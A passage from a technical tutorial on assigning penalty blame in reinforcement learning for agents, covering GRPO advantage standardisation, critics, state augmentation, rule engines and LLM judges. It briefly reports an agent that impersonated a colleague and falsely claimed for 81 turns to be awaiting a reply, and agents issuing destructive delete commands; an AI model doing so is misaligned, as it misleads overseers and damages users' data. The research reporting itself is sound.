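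Write y_t = 1 for a shortcut at step t and 0 for a detour. One episode's estimate of the gradient for θ_t is

$$g_t = (R - \mathbb{E}[R])\,(y_t - \tfrac12),$$

and its average is the covariance of R and y_t. This equals the variance of y_t, 0.25, times the amount that a shortcut at that step adds to the return:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = 0.25 \;\text{ for an innocent step}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_4] = 0.25\,(1-M).$$

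At M = 10 the averages are +0.25 and −2.25. With enough episodes, the learner moves towards the best feasible policy. The sign at step 4 changes at M = 1, the penalty threshold. The spread of blame is therefore noise around a correct average.

When the penalty is small, a violating episode can have the opposite effect and make the forbidden shortcut more likely. At M = 2 the mean return is 4, and a violating episode with six or more permitted shortcuts returns at least 5. About a quarter of violating episodes reach this return and so reinforce the violation, although M is twice the threshold and the average gradient at step 4 is −0.25. At M = 10 no violating episode has a return above the mean.

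### How many episodes it takes

The noise follows from the variance of the return. Since (y_t − ½)² is always 1/4, the mean square of g_t is Var(R)/4. The nine innocent steps contribute 1/4 each to Var(R), and step 4 contributes (1 − M)²/4. For an innocent step, subtracting the squared mean of 1/16 gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_t) = \frac{9+(1-M)^2}{16} - \frac{1}{16} = \frac{8+(1-M)^2}{16}.$$

Averaging over n episodes divides this variance by n. The signal of 0.25 equals the noise, measured as one standard error, when

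$$n = 8 + (M-1)^2.$$

At step 4, the same calculation gives a variance of 9/16 for every M, so n = 9/(M − 1)². In the table, a value below 1 means one episode is more than enough.

| M | Episodes for signal to equal noise, innocent step | The same, step 4 | Chance that a batch of 32 moves an innocent step the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3% |
| 10 | 89 | 0.11 | 27% |
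| 100 | 9,809 | 0.0009 | 43% |

The first two rows match because the forbidden shortcut is worth +1 in one and −1 in the other, which have the same magnitude. The last three rows have the same optimal policy, but learning the innocent steps takes about a thousand times as much data at M = 100 as at M = 2. A large penalty makes step 4 very easy to learn but the other nine steps much harder.

A better baseline cannot fix this. The constant baseline that gives the least noise is the average return, with each episode weighted by the squared length of its log-probability gradient (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let Gains FADE*). In the ten-step example that length is the same for every episode, so the mean return is already the best choice. Without a penalty, dropping this baseline would raise the number of episodes required from 9 to 109, but at M = 100 the number would rise only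 from 9,809 to about 17,900. Most of the noise at M = 100 comes from the gap between the returns of violating and feasible episodes, which subtracting a constant does not change.

### Rare violations

As the learner improves, violations can become too rare to appear in most batches. If 1 per cent of episodes violate the constraint, the chance that a batch of 32 contains no violation is 0.99³², or 72 per cent. Updates from those batches contain no information about the constraint.

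A violation makes the update much larger. In the ten-step example with M = 100, the forbidden shortcut at probability 0.01 and the rest still at 1/2, a batch without a violation gives a gradient of about −0.01 for θ_4. A batch with one violation gives about −3 for θ_4 and about ±1.5 for each step that played no part in the violation, which is six times that step's own signal. The true gradient for θ_4 is −0.98, and hardly any batch gives an estimate close to it.

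Increasing the penalty M does not make a rare violation easier to learn from. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) analyses the general case of a gradient that is zero except with probability p. If its mean is G, its variance is G²(1/p − 1). At p = 0.01 the variance is 99G², so it takes 99 episodes to bring the standard error of the average down to G. A larger penalty scales G and the standard error equally, so the number of episodes needed stays the same. With few samples, the estimate usually misses the rare event and is far from G, even though it is unbiased.

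The penalty disturbs the innocent steps less when the forbidden shortcut is rare. If the shortcut has probability q, the number of episodes needed for those steps becomes 8 + 4q(1 − q)(M − 1)². At q = 0.01 this is 11 for M = 10, close to the level without a penalty, but still 396 for M = 100. A moderate penalty therefore stops disturbing the rest of the policy soon after the learner has mostly learned to avoid the shortcut.

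Methods that compare attempts within a group get less information from the penalty, because their groups are small. At a 1 per cent violation rate, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no violation. A group in which every episode breaks the rule is just as uninformative, because subtracting the group's mean removes the penalty from all eight and leaves only the task reward to train on. If 95 per cent of episodes break the rule, as can happen early in training, two-thirds of groups are of this kind.

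*Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recorded the end state of this process in a model trained with GRPO to answer questions about driving scenes. By the end of 500 updates, every logged group of eight answers had identical rewards and produced no gradient, including groups that were all wrong on difficult scenes. The paper proposes giving safety-critical questions a higher weight, but that alone would not restart learning in such a group, because eight equal rewards multiplied by the same weight are still equal.

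### Delay and the point of no return

The ten-step example is easy because a single action causes the penalty, the penalty comes a fixed number of steps later, and the action has its own parameter. Real tasks relax all three conditions.

Delaying the penalty increases the number of actions blamed for the violation. If the environment applied the penalty M at step 4, return-to-go would exclude it from the updates for steps 5 to 10, but a penalty applied at the end affects every step. In a longer episode, the penalty adds the same amount of noise at each step that didn't cause the violation, but there are more of these steps.

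In language-model agents, a fault often occurs long before its visible symptom. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several models work together. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A penalty at the end of that run would give the renaming and each of those 81 turns the same negative advantage, lowering the probability of them all.

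Blaming the opening steps by default would not work either. *InT* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of first errors in wrong reasoning traces occur after the fiftieth step. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that failed attempts tend to be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones, so a penalised response often has many steps where the error could be.

The update also makes actions taken after the point of no return less likely, even though nothing the learner does by then can affect whether it receives the penalty. In the four-stop delivery example from Bi and colleagues, the mistake is visiting the fourth customer before the third. The update lowers the probability of the vehicle's later moves too, however good they are.

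Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where coding agents reach this point. They took a failed run, rebuilt the state after a chosen step, restarted the agent from there many times and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate after step t is the *prefix value*, V. The drop from one step to the next,

$$\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t,$$

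is the responsibility of the action between them. In an environment without randomness it is exactly the negative of the action's advantage. The drops over a failed run add up to the success rate at the start, so blame can be concentrated in one step or spread over several. The study places the point of no return where the success rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below 15 per cent and stays there.

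The same definition works for a hard constraint if V is the probability of finishing without a violation. In the ten-step example, V is 1/2 until the agent takes the forbidden shortcut at step 4 and 0 afterwards, so all the responsibility falls on step 4.

Shen and colleagues then compared these measurements with the judgement of four language models, which read the transcripts and marked the first mistake. Of the 162 steps the models marked across 47 failed runs of one agent, only 7 coincided with the largest drop in success rate, and 43 came after the point of no return. The success rate did not fall at all at two-thirds of the marked steps. A human annotator did little better, since 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels showed no drop. These results weaken the evidence on delay, because both Wang and colleagues and *InT* relied on language models to locate the errors. The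 measured curves are more trustworthy, but each took 331 restarts on average, and about a quarter of the runs could not be replayed exactly.

### Violations with no single cause

Some rules limit a total, such as energy used, money spent or damage done. Suppose the ten-step task allowed any shortcuts but gave a penalty of M for taking more than seven. If the agent takes eight, the eighth exceeds the limit, but skipping any earlier one would also have prevented the violation, so no single step is responsible for it.

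A given shortcut determines whether the episode is penalised only if exactly seven of the other nine actions are shortcuts, which has probability 36/512, or 7 per cent, under the initial policy. The expected gradient is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 0.07M) at every step. The penalty threshold for this rule is 10 − 7 = 3. At M = 10, more than three times the threshold, the gradient is still +0.07 for all ten shortcuts, so the first updates make violations more common. The penalty is large enough to make compliance the best policy, but each shortcut's expected share of it is at first smaller than the shortcut's own reward.

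### Shared parameters

So far each step has had its own parameter. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so changing how it responds in one state also changes how it responds in others.

In the extreme case, a single θ sets the shortcut probability at all ten steps. Its gradient at the start of training is the sum of the ten per-step gradients, 0.25 × (10 − M). The learner therefore takes every shortcut, including the forbidden one, if M is below 10, and none if M is above 10. No value of M produces the best feasible policy, because the policy cannot treat step 4 differently from the other steps.

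Most networks can tell the steps apart but begin by treating them alike. A simple model of this adds a shared parameter w to each step's own θ_t before applying the logistic function. After one average update with learning rate η, the combined value for an innocent shortcut has changed by

$$0.25\,\eta\,(11 - M).$$

At M = 10 the shortcut becomes slightly more likely. At M = 100 the change is −22η, so the average update strongly discourages an action that the best policy always takes. More episodes do not help, because this is already the average update and contains no noise. The gradient also correctly points in the direction of fastest improvement. Avoiding one heavily penalised shortcut increases the return by more than losing nine permitted ones reduces it, and changing the shared parameter is a quick way to avoid the penalty. The separate parameters can undo the damage later if the learner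 still tries the permitted shortcuts often enough to see their reward.

### What standardising the advantages does

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, changes what M does. Write the return as T − Mv, where T is the task reward and v is 1 for a violating episode and 0 for a feasible one. If a fraction q of the group violates the rule and M is large compared with the differences in T, the standard deviation is close to M√(q(1 − q)). Dividing by it gives

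$$A_{\text{violating}} \approx -\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{feasible}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

M has cancelled. With one violation in a group of eight, the violating episode has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38, whether M is 100 or 10,000. M has an effect only on the task reward, one unit of which now counts for

$$\frac{1}{M\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

In that group of eight, one unit of task reward adds 0.03 to the advantage at M = 100 and 0.003 at M = 1,000. The figures below are for the ten-step example under its initial policy, using the exact standard deviation.

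| M | Average advantage of a violating episode | Value of one permitted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10 | −0.95 | 0.21 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0.002 |

Raising M from 10 to 100 to make the learner more careful leaves the pressure against violations almost unchanged and, in groups that contain a violation, cuts the pressure to do the task by a factor of ten. The division multiplies all gradients in a group by the same number, so the signal-to-noise ratios in the table above stay the same, but the balance between groups changes. The learner still gets the full task signal from groups without a violation, and it learns almost nothing from the others except to avoid the violation.

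*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated the cancellation with a small reward instead of a large penalty. Agents in a simulated household received a bonus for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the differences in reward, and standardising scaled those differences up to unit standard deviation. At bonus coefficients of 0.01 to 0.1, the agent ended up predicting well but completing at most 1 per cent of its tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the bonus. Wang notes that the coefficient cancels only while the bonus dominates the spread of rewards. The same condition applies to M.

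Removing the division does not always help. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO reached 76 per cent correct formatting, while GRPO without the division reached 0. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests that standardising helps when differences in reward are reliable and harms when they are small and noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the noise in a standardised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Groups of safe, nearly identical episodes are most at risk, because the division turns trivial differences between them into full-sized advantages.

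The imbalance between penalty and task reward exists even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when a total reward is the sum of uncorrelated parts, each part's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. In the ten-step example, one innocent shortcut has a correlation with the advantage of 0.11 at M = 10 and 0.01 at M = 100. Scaling the advantage does not change these correlations. In their test with three rewards of very different spread, GRPO learned the two smaller ones slowly or not at all, with or without the division. In a translation task with rewards for accuracy and for easily readable Japanese, readability varied more, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example,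 it returned simplified English instead of Japanese.

Their remedy, which *GDPO* also uses, is to standardise each reward separately before adding them. This protects the task reward, but the designer no longer controls the size of the penalty. In the ten-step example, the effective penalty starts at 3.2. As the policy becomes certain to take the permitted shortcuts, only the forbidden shortcut still causes variation in the task reward, and the effective penalty falls towards 1, the threshold. A designer who uses this method for a hard constraint needs to explicitly weight the standardised penalty.

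*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of rewards and changes only the divisor. In one of its examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the variance that GRPO divides by. In the ten-step task at M = 10, the forbidden step accounts for 90 per cent. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which do not depend on scale. On four coding benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent. The drawback is that the divisor no longer grows with M, so a large penalty again enters the update at its full size, along with the noise.

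### One advantage for every token

A language model's actions are the tokens (words or word fragments) it writes one at a time, and a response can contain thousands. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. The return from each position is the same final reward, and the baseline is a single group mean, so neither depends on the position. As a result, GRPO can't rank the tokens within a response, only whole responses against each other.

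This comes from the baseline as much as from the reward. A critic that estimated the expected reward after each token would give different advantages at different positions, even with a single reward at the end. Mishra and colleagues also describe a bias that grows with each step when GRPO is used on tasks with intermediate rewards. This bias makes the advantage a less accurate estimate of how good each action is. It doesn't change the direction of the average gradient before any division by the standard deviation, because past rewards and the baseline average out, as in the ten-step example.

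They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and examined the gradients of individual responses. In groups of two, four or eight responses, the gradients varied in only about two independent directions. Two gradients can't vary in more than two, so only the results for the larger groups are informative. In those groups, the extra responses improved the gradient estimate but added little detail about what to change.

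Lowering a probability is also less informative in a language model than in the ten-step task, where making the shortcut less likely makes the detour more likely. When an update makes one token less likely, the freed probability is spread across all the others. Decugis and colleagues tested how much weight to give failed responses, using models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. Extra weight on failures made the models' choices more random, and too much could block learning. Extra weight on successes made the choices too narrow. They recommend starting with the two in balance, which subtracting the group mean achieves automatically.

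### When penalising wrong answers hurts right ones

A language model shares parameters between responses, which adds a systematic effect to this noise. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this effect *lazy likelihood displacement*, in which training on a question makes its correct responses barely more likely, or even less likely.

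To isolate the effect, they generated eight responses to each mathematics question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong responses. They made a single GRPO update on each question, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and reset the model before the next question. They tested three models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, the correct responses to some questions became only slightly more likely, and in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correct responses to a significant share of questions became less likely. When they repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero, the gains were much larger, and several times as large for many questions.

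The wrong responses that caused this harm were often nearly right. In one example, the question is how many prime numbers below 30 are odd, and the incorrect response lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the final set and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the whole response, including words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection" that the correct solution also needs. According to the paper's theorem, the harm from a penalised token grows with the similarity between the model's internal representations at that token and at tokens of the correct responses, weighted by how alike the model's prediction errors are at the two places. In a realistic model, this weighted similarity plays the role of the shared parameter w in the previous example.

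Dropping all penalties on wrong answers lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent. Deng and colleagues instead estimate how much penalising each token harms the correct responses in its group, and reduce the penalty only on tokens above a threshold. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens helped consistently, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) extends the analysis to tokens in correct responses, which can also raise or lower the probability of other correct responses.

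| Model | GRPO | With the token-level remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics version | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| 3 billion | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The average benchmark gains over the five tests are modest. For the 3-billion-parameter model, almost all of the improvement comes from one test, where the score rose by 12.5 percentage points. Scores fell on two of the other four. The single-update results support the mechanism more strongly than these averages support the remedy.

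The effect can be much more serious for agents that act over several turns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 updates in all four versions they tried. In the run they examined closely, the probability of correct responses stagnated and then declined from about update 60, while the reward was still rising. After update 120, that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. During this phase, a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

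By update 140, about 60 per cent of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Penalising these responses also penalised their good searches. The same problem arises when an agent breaks a rule late in an otherwise proper procedure, since most of its transcript could come from a run that followed the rules.

Their remedy adds a loss term whenever an update lowers the total probability of an action in a response with a non-negative advantage, and applies it only to the tokens whose probability fell. With a weight of 0.2, training no longer collapsed, while a weight of 0.01 only postponed the collapse from about update 200 to 220. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question-answering tests was 0.48, compared with 0.35 for the best version of the GRPO model from before its collapse. The result supports displacement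 as a cause of the collapse but does not prove it, because the added term also restrains the policy in general, and that alone might have kept the gradients from exploding.

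## Directing the penalty at the responsible action

A policy learns faster from a penalty that falls only on the responsible action. Some ways of arranging this need only a small change to the simulator, and it makes sense to try these first. Others need a program that checks every action, or thousands of labelled episodes.

### Charge the penalty when the violation happens

The simplest change is to apply the penalty M at the step that breaks the rule and weight each action by its return-to-go instead of the full return. In the ten-step example, this removes the penalty from the updates for steps 5 to 10, but not from those for steps 1 to 3, because they come before the violation.

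A critic can clear those steps too. Let V(s) be the return to be expected from state s onwards. The *one-step advantage* compares the expected return before an action with the expected return just after it:

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Under the initial policy, each step where the shortcut is permitted is worth 0.5 on average. The one-step advantage there is +0.5 for the shortcut and −0.5 for the detour, however large M is. The penalty now affects only the step that caused it, step 4, where the advantage with M = 10 is −4.5 for the forbidden shortcut and +4.5 for the detour.

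The table gives the number of episodes at which signal equals noise for M = 10, with the average subtracted as a baseline. A zero means that each episode alone gives the exact gradient.

| Step | Full return | Return-to-go | One-step advantage, exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
| 3 | 89 | 87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 89 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

Real critics make errors, and PPO rarely relies on one-step advantages alone. It usually adds the one-step advantages of later steps, weighted by λ, λ², λ³ and so on, which is called *generalised advantage estimation*. At λ = 0 only the current step counts, while λ = 1 gives the return-to-go minus the critic's prediction. Low and colleagues used the common setting of 0.95. In the ten-step example, that setting keeps most of the noise, and step 3 still needs 77 episodes, compared with 20 at λ = 0.5. If adding a critic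 brings little improvement, a lower λ is worth trying, although the update then depends more on the critic's accuracy.

The timing of the penalty matters even more with a critic. Suppose the environment applies the penalty M only after step 10. The state contains only the step number, so the critic predicts the same return from step 5 onwards whether or not the learner broke the rule. The forbidden shortcut therefore has a one-step advantage of +0.5, like any other shortcut, and the average update makes it more likely no matter how large M is. The penalty counts against whichever action the learner took at step 10.

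Discounting also shifts credit toward late steps. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounted returns give substantial credit to events near an outcome even when they contributed little, while the signal for distant causes may become too weak to use. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty M applied at the end, in step 10, the return-to-go at step 10 includes the full M, but the return-to-go at step 4 includes only 0.53M. Applying the penalty at step 4 instead includes the full M in that step's return-to-go.

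This change does not help if the violation was already unavoidable. In that case, the penalty belongs at the point where it became unavoidable, as Massiani and colleagues recommend.

### Put the violation or the budget into the state

Sometimes the penalty has to be delayed, for example because an outside system scores only finished episodes. If the simulator can still record the violation, the designer can add a flag to the state that switches from 0 to 1 when it happens. In the ten-step example, the expected return from step 5 is then 3 − M with the flag on and 3 with it off. This difference enters the one-step advantages at step 4, which are again −4.5 and +4.5. At step 10, the critic's value estimate already includes the penalty, so the advantage there is only the action's own ±0.5. But the critic has to learn these values first. If it learns from its own next-step predictions, the penalty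 spreads back from step 10 only gradually, and until the penalty reaches the estimate at step 5, the update at step 4 has the wrong sign.

When a rule limits a total, the state should include the amount used so far. In the previous section's example, which allowed at most seven shortcuts, the first updates made violations more common, partly because the policy's only input was the step number. Once the state includes the count, the policy can treat the eighth shortcut differently from the others. With M = 10, a shortcut at the last step is worth −9 if the learner has already taken exactly seven and +1 if it has taken fewer.

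*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) traces this idea to Sauté RL, a 2022 method that added the remaining safety budget to the state to target constraints that hold almost surely. Later work changed the budget during training or handled constraints that must hold at every step. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), safety depends on both the state and the remaining budget, because the same state can be acceptable with plenty of budget left and unacceptable with little. If costs are discounted, the method also divides the remaining budget by γ at each step to keep the accounting exact.

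In 2024, Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, combined the running total with a penalty that applies only to violating episodes. Let c be the cost so far, d the cost of the current step, c_max the limit and w the weight of the penalty. The learner receives

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{while } c+d \le c_{\max},\\[2pt] r_t - w\,(c+d)/\gamma^t & \text{at the step that crosses the limit},\\[2pt] r_t - w\,d/\gamma^t & \text{at every later step}. \end{cases}$$

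Summed over an episode, the penalties leave a feasible episode's return unchanged and reduce a violating episode's return by w times its total cost. Dividing each penalty by γ^t cancels the discounting, so a long delay no longer shrinks it. However, the raw penalties become very large late in long episodes, which makes the critic harder to train. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies a penalty at step 500 by 152.

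Their six-state example shows why it helps not to penalize feasible episodes. The learner chooses between three routes. Two of them earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The limit is 4, and the policy must give each choice a probability of at least 0.1. The standard Lagrangian penalty subtracts w times the cost from every route, so the third route scores highest only if 3 − 3w > 8 − 5w, or w > 2.5. If only violating routes are penalized, the condition is 3 > 8 − 5w, or w > 1. Jiang and colleagues found the safe policy at weights of 2.6 and 1.1, respectively. At w = 1, the penalty on a violating route is 5, which equals the penalty threshold, 8 − 3.

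"Safe" here refers to the average cost. The forced minimum probabilities make the policy take a violating route in 20 per cent of episodes. The paper reports an average cost of 3.8, but its own numbers give 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. Without the forced randomness, the policy would take the lower-cost route every time for any w above 1.

The benchmarks also measured average cost over five runs per method. In a gridworld with pits and a limit of 2, both of the proposed algorithms stayed within the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward but exceeded the limit by more than twice its value, and another method converged last and never met the limit. On two simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 15, the proposed actor-critic algorithm earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. Constrained policy optimisation matched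 its reward but was less safe. These results do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the actor-critic algorithm also selects only actions whose estimated total cost stays within the limit.

When the constraint is a known formula, the designer can calculate each step's share of the penalty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for vehicles that distribute medical supplies or pesticide. A step's share depends on how its delivery enters the formula. If region A must not receive more than region B, a step that serves only A loses half of the current penalty weight, and a step that serves only B gains the same amount.

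This works for limits on average amounts, as Zhang and colleagues define theirs, but less well for a hard limit on a total. Under the seven-shortcut rule, equal shares would penalize every shortcut, including the first seven, so the best policy would be to take either all ten or none. Including a running count of shortcuts in the state avoids this.

### Attach the penalty to an action that a program can check

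GRPO has no critic, so a better state does not help it directly. *ProCAP* (2026) describes how, for agents that act over many turns, GRPO's update therefore rewards harmful turns in successful episodes and penalises useful turns in failed ones. But many of the rules these agents must follow concern single actions, and ordinary software can check them.

Li and Shi's method uses such checks. Before each action takes effect, a rule engine examines the current state and the proposed action. If the action breaks a rule, the training code penalizes only that action's tokens. If the action meets an obligation, such as completing a bank's authentication, its tokens receive a credit. The ordinary outcome reward still applies to the whole episode.

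The code standardises the outcome rewards and the rule signals separately before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues did to stop one reward from dominating another. On a simulated chain of file operations, combining the rule signals into a single return doubled the number of episodes needed to reach the target success rate.

Their argument for the second channel starts from the fact that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If O is the outcome reward, Φ the score for following the rules and β its weight, the variance of the total reward in a group is

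$$\mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When all attempts fail or all succeed, O is constant and only the middle term remains. The agent can therefore still learn to follow the rules from a group of attempts that all failed. In the file-operation experiments, outcome-only training produced no gradient in 65 per cent of updates, compared with 8 per cent when the agent also received rule signals. A stricter test used an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs that it could not fix. Productive actions per episode stayed at about 1.5 with outcome rewards alone, but rose to 6.5 and 11.4 in two runs with rule signals. The credits directly rewarded some of those actions, but there was also less penalised behaviour, such as repeating a failed command. The model fixed no bugs under either kind of training.

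The rule signal also vanishes when every attempt in a group breaks the same rule equally often, which can happen early in training. Li and Shi therefore add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour at the start. They fade out the rule signals once the agent complies consistently.

With this full recipe, nearly all episodes on the simulated administration and customer-service tasks were free of violations, and task success stayed high. The main text reports five seeds for the 4-billion-parameter model. The number of seeds for the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models is uncertain, because the chart covering all three sizes gives three seeds in its title and five in its caption.

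The more realistic test was TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands inside a sealed container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or a database. The figures are means and standard deviations over five seeds with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | With rule penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
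| Tasks solved | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent with the penalty took more productive actions and broke fewer rules. It committed about 0.05 violations per productive action, compared with about 0.9 for the agent without the penalty. The difference in their success rates is well within the noise. Both agents failed almost nine tasks in ten, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance. The agent with the penalty still averaged 0.66 violations per episode, with a spread between seeds almost as large as the mean, so the penalty is an improvement but does not satisfy a hard constraint.

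Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can detect, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps simply by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent has something to move towards.
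4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action, and choose a target that it cannot satisfy by a trick.

The evidence for the second rule comes from a 30-billion-parameter model that proved theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The researchers penalised failed proof steps and gave no reward for finished proofs. Success fell to zero on all three seeds, because an agent can avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse on only one of the three seeds, while three signals without a penalty sustained learning on every seed. The test is extreme, since failed steps are a normal part of proof search and break no rule. It supports the warning against using a penalty alone more than it measures the risk of the full recipe.

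The task for the fourth rule required the agent to read an access file and request permission before editing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the edit silently failed. No method based on rewards alone solved this task, because the agent never tried the required step and so never received credit for it. A single demonstration generated from the rules was enough for the agent to solve every new instance.

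A milder alternative to a penalty is to leave bad actions out of the update. *SWE-MeM* (2026), which trains coding agents to manage their own memory, masks steps with malformed or repetitive tool calls in successful episodes, so the agent is not rewarded for those calls when the episode succeeds. Masking avoids reinforcing a violation but does not discourage it, so it is too weak to enforce a hard constraint on its own.

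Attaching a penalty only to the violating action assumes that this action is at fault. Earlier actions receive no penalty, as if the discount factor for the penalty were zero. This works for a call placed outside business hours, because the agent could have waited. But when a robot falls or a delivery arrives late, the last action before the violation may have had no safe alternative. In those cases, the penalty has to reach earlier actions through a return and a critic, or the rule has to forbid the earlier mistake directly.

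### When no program can check the action

Some rules depend on judgement, and a language model can be used to check them. Li and Shi tried this on customer-service tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that judged its own actions. It caught every violation that the rule engine caught, and 94 per cent of the violations it flagged were real. Yet training on its judgements left 0.94 violations per episode and no solved tasks, while training with the rule engine and the same penalties reduced violations to 0.38 and raised success to 33 per cent. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the judge's false positives, since a frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way. Training with the rule engine was not reliable either, as its mean success of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three seeds is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

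*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds more safeguards around the judge. After each episode, the agent lists its errors, giving the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step for each. Software discards any entry whose quotation does not match. To set a weight for each type of error, the method compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and estimates how strongly that type is associated with failure. It then divides a limited penalty among the listed steps in proportion to these weights. The total penalty is smaller than the difference in score between success and failure, so a flawed success still scores higher than a failure.

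A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 91.0 per cent of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 71.6 per cent when the same starting model was trained with GRPO. An earlier version that spread the penalty over all steps reached 77.6 per cent, but it also differed in other ways, so precise placement may not account for the whole gap. The advantage disappeared on question-answering tasks of at most four steps, where the outcome comes soon after any error.

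Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their method penalizes the right step. Another language model marked the decisive error in 300 failed episodes, and they ranked the steps of each episode by penalty. A score of 1 means the marked step always came first. Their method scored 0.494, a method that compares attempts passing through the same state scored 0.303, and random ranking scored 0.266. These marks are doubtful, because the language models that Shen and colleagues tested often marked harmless steps. The quotation check has a similar limit, because it proves that the agent took the quoted action but not that the action did harm.

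### Learn the blame from labelled episodes

In the hardest case, a person or a monitor can only accept or reject a whole episode or a long stretch of one. The learner then has to work out from many of these labels which actions lead to rejection.

The simplest approach is to give every step the label of the segment it belongs to. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) cut episodes into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A classifier then learns how often each state-action pair comes from a safe segment, and the method assigns a cost of 1 to pairs that do so less than half the time. Truly unsafe steps always carry the right label, so with enough data the method can only err by labeling safe steps unsafe. A policy that satisfies the constraint under the learned cost then also satisfies it under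 the true cost.

How often the method misclassifies safe steps depends on the policy. Suppose the evaluator labels whole episodes of the ten-step task. If the learner takes the forbidden shortcut 40 per cent of the time, each safe action comes from a safe episode 60 per cent of the time, and the method correctly classifies it as safe. If the learner takes the shortcut 60 per cent of the time, the method classifies every safe action as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove the general version of this result and show that the error is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

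They labelled every step individually in their driving scenarios, because an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. They did the same on four of their 11 benchmark tasks, where the vehicle touches small obstacles only briefly. On seven of the 11 tasks, over six seeds, the method came within about 80 per cent of the performance of the best run given the true cost.

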